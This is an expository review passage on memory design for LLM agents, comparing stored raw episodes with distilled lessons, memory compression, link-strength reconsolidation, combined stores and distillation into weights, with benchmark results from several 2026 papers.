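Lessons can work better than raw episodes. Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* by giving a 36-billion-weight model the same number of past examples in either form. Raw episodes were slightly better for mathematics, but lessons were better for shopping on WebShop and for fixing software, where the full records contain a lot of irrelevant material. Adding more raw episodes could lower performance once the prompt became too long. The comparison somewhat favoured the lessons, because the model wrote each one from several attempts at a problem, while the raw version showed only one successful attempt.

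Shen and colleagues then reduced the number of lessons without rewriting them. They grouped similar lessons into clusters and kept the one closest to the centre of each cluster. Performance was best at an intermediate memory size. A very small memory had lost too much, while the full one contained many near-copies. Compared with the full memory, the intermediate one supplied lessons that were less similar to the task on average but more varied, so the model had more than one approach to draw on.

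Jayaram and colleagues at IBM also found that compression can go too far. Their agent worked in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and shopping. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290 lessons from 147 episodes and merged two lessons only if following one was equivalent to following the other. This left 191 lessons, of which 144 had come up only once. With all 191 in the prompt, the share of tasks completed rose from 79.8% to 89.3%. An earlier version that condensed everything into 12 rules reached only 82.7%. Most of the benefit came from specific lessons that a summary would omit.

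A weaker model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, did better with a selection of lessons than with all of them. Its completion rose from 39.9% without lessons to 51.2% with all 199 of its lessons, and to 55.4% when the software selected about 29 for each task. Jayaram and colleagues did not compare either model's lessons with raw episodes. They also built each set of lessons before testing, so their results do not show that such a memory would remain useful if it were constantly updated.

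Zhang and colleagues compared keeping episodes with writing lessons across ten combinations of model and benchmark. In eight of them, at least one way of keeping episodes beat every lesson-writing method they tested. Both exceptions were on AppWorld, where ACE, a method that maintains a growing playbook, did better than the best set of episodes. It scored 76% against 73% with one model when it had the correct answers, and 74% against 70% with another model without them. But the "raw" episodes were also summaries, each written once by a language model, so the results are stronger evidence against repeatedly combining and rewriting lessons than against compression itself.

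### Changing the links and leaving the text alone

A memory can also adapt through use without its contents changing. In neuroscience, reconsolidation is the process in which a recalled memory becomes temporarily open to change and then stabilises again. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a network of linked records. After the agent answers a question, a language model reviews the retrieved records and selects which links between them to add, strengthen or weaken.

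Each link has a strength of at most 1, and the model gives each change a confidence between 0 and 1. To strengthen a link, the system calculates

new strength = old strength + confidence × (1 − old strength)

If the confidence is 0.5, a link's strength rises from 0.6 to 0.8. A second update at the same confidence would raise it to 0.9, so repeated strengthening brings it closer to 1 in ever smaller steps. Weakening lowers the strength towards a minimum in the same way.

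These updates raised accuracy from 73.96% to 75.97% on one test of questions about long conversations, and from 62.98% to 65.11% on another. Shuffling the questions made little difference on the first test, so the gain there did not depend on a particular order. Both gains are small, and the tests measured recall of facts from conversations, while Zhang and colleagues measured skill at new tasks. Still, changing only the links avoids the risk of destroying a record with a mistaken rewrite.

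### Keeping both episodes and lessons

An agent could avoid the risk of rewriting its memory by keeping every episode, but it would eventually have too many to fit in a prompt. In the puzzle tests, 400 examples with solutions took up about 250,000 tokens, so a million-token prompt would hold only about 1,600. The agent could get around this limit by searching for a few relevant episodes, but it would have to find the right ones and work out what they have in common each time. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) reports that raw episodes became less useful as histories grew longer. It recommends storing detailed records but giving the agent a short account written for the current task.

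Many designs therefore have two stores, one for episodes and one for lessons. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes ExpeL, an early example, as combining records of particular cases with general insights. This resembles the division in the theory of complementary learning systems, but the neocortex learns slowly, while an agent may rewrite all its lessons after a single task.

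When Zhang and colleagues let an agent decide what to keep, it stored mostly episodes and wrote few lessons. The episodes alone gave almost all the benefit, the lessons alone gave none, and the two together were a few points better than the episodes alone. Over ten runs, letting the agent choose gave higher final accuracy than requiring it to write lessons when each update covered one puzzle (49.0% against 43.2%), but lower accuracy when each update covered eight (39.8% against 47.8%).

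In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested the combination more broadly, with three models on household, shopping and science tasks. On average, agents succeeded on 53.5% of tasks with stored episodes, 49.0% with stored lessons and 49.3% with both. The best method kept only the episodes and succeeded on 59.9%. For each new task, it either used similar episodes directly or wrote guidance from them, which it discarded afterwards. It also made the fewest calls to the language model.

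Part of that advantage may come from choosing a suitable kind of guidance for each task. A narrower test compared agents that stored the guidance they wrote with agents that discarded it, and discarding was better in all four cases. Agents using Llama-4-Scout, a Meta model, succeeded on 54.7% of household tasks when they discarded their guidance and 26.7% when they stored it. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%.

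Stored lessons can also contaminate the episodes. If a bad lesson leads an agent to act wrongly, the episode records the wrong action, and a model that later reads the episode may draw the same bad lesson from it, even if the original lesson has been deleted. Temporary guidance reduces this risk, but bad guidance can still affect the stored episode.

Storing a memory with its source can help in other ways. In *Drawing on Memory*, Stern and Nadel (2026) had an agent store each fact with a short description of the scene where it learned the fact. The agent correctly answered 73.7% of 99 questions about past conversations, compared with 53.5% when it stored facts alone. *Memory Beyond Recall* (2026) describes a system that links each new fact to the one it replaces, so the agent can see how a user's circumstances or preferences have changed.

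Lessons may be more useful as training material than as text in a prompt. *Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026) tested a model that learned from its own stored experience by changing its weights. Adding lessons to the episodes improved results in biology, chemistry and physics, and the method worked better than supplying the same kind of memory in the prompt. An agent that learns this way no longer has to keep its lessons as text, but each new lesson changes weights that also store its other knowledge.
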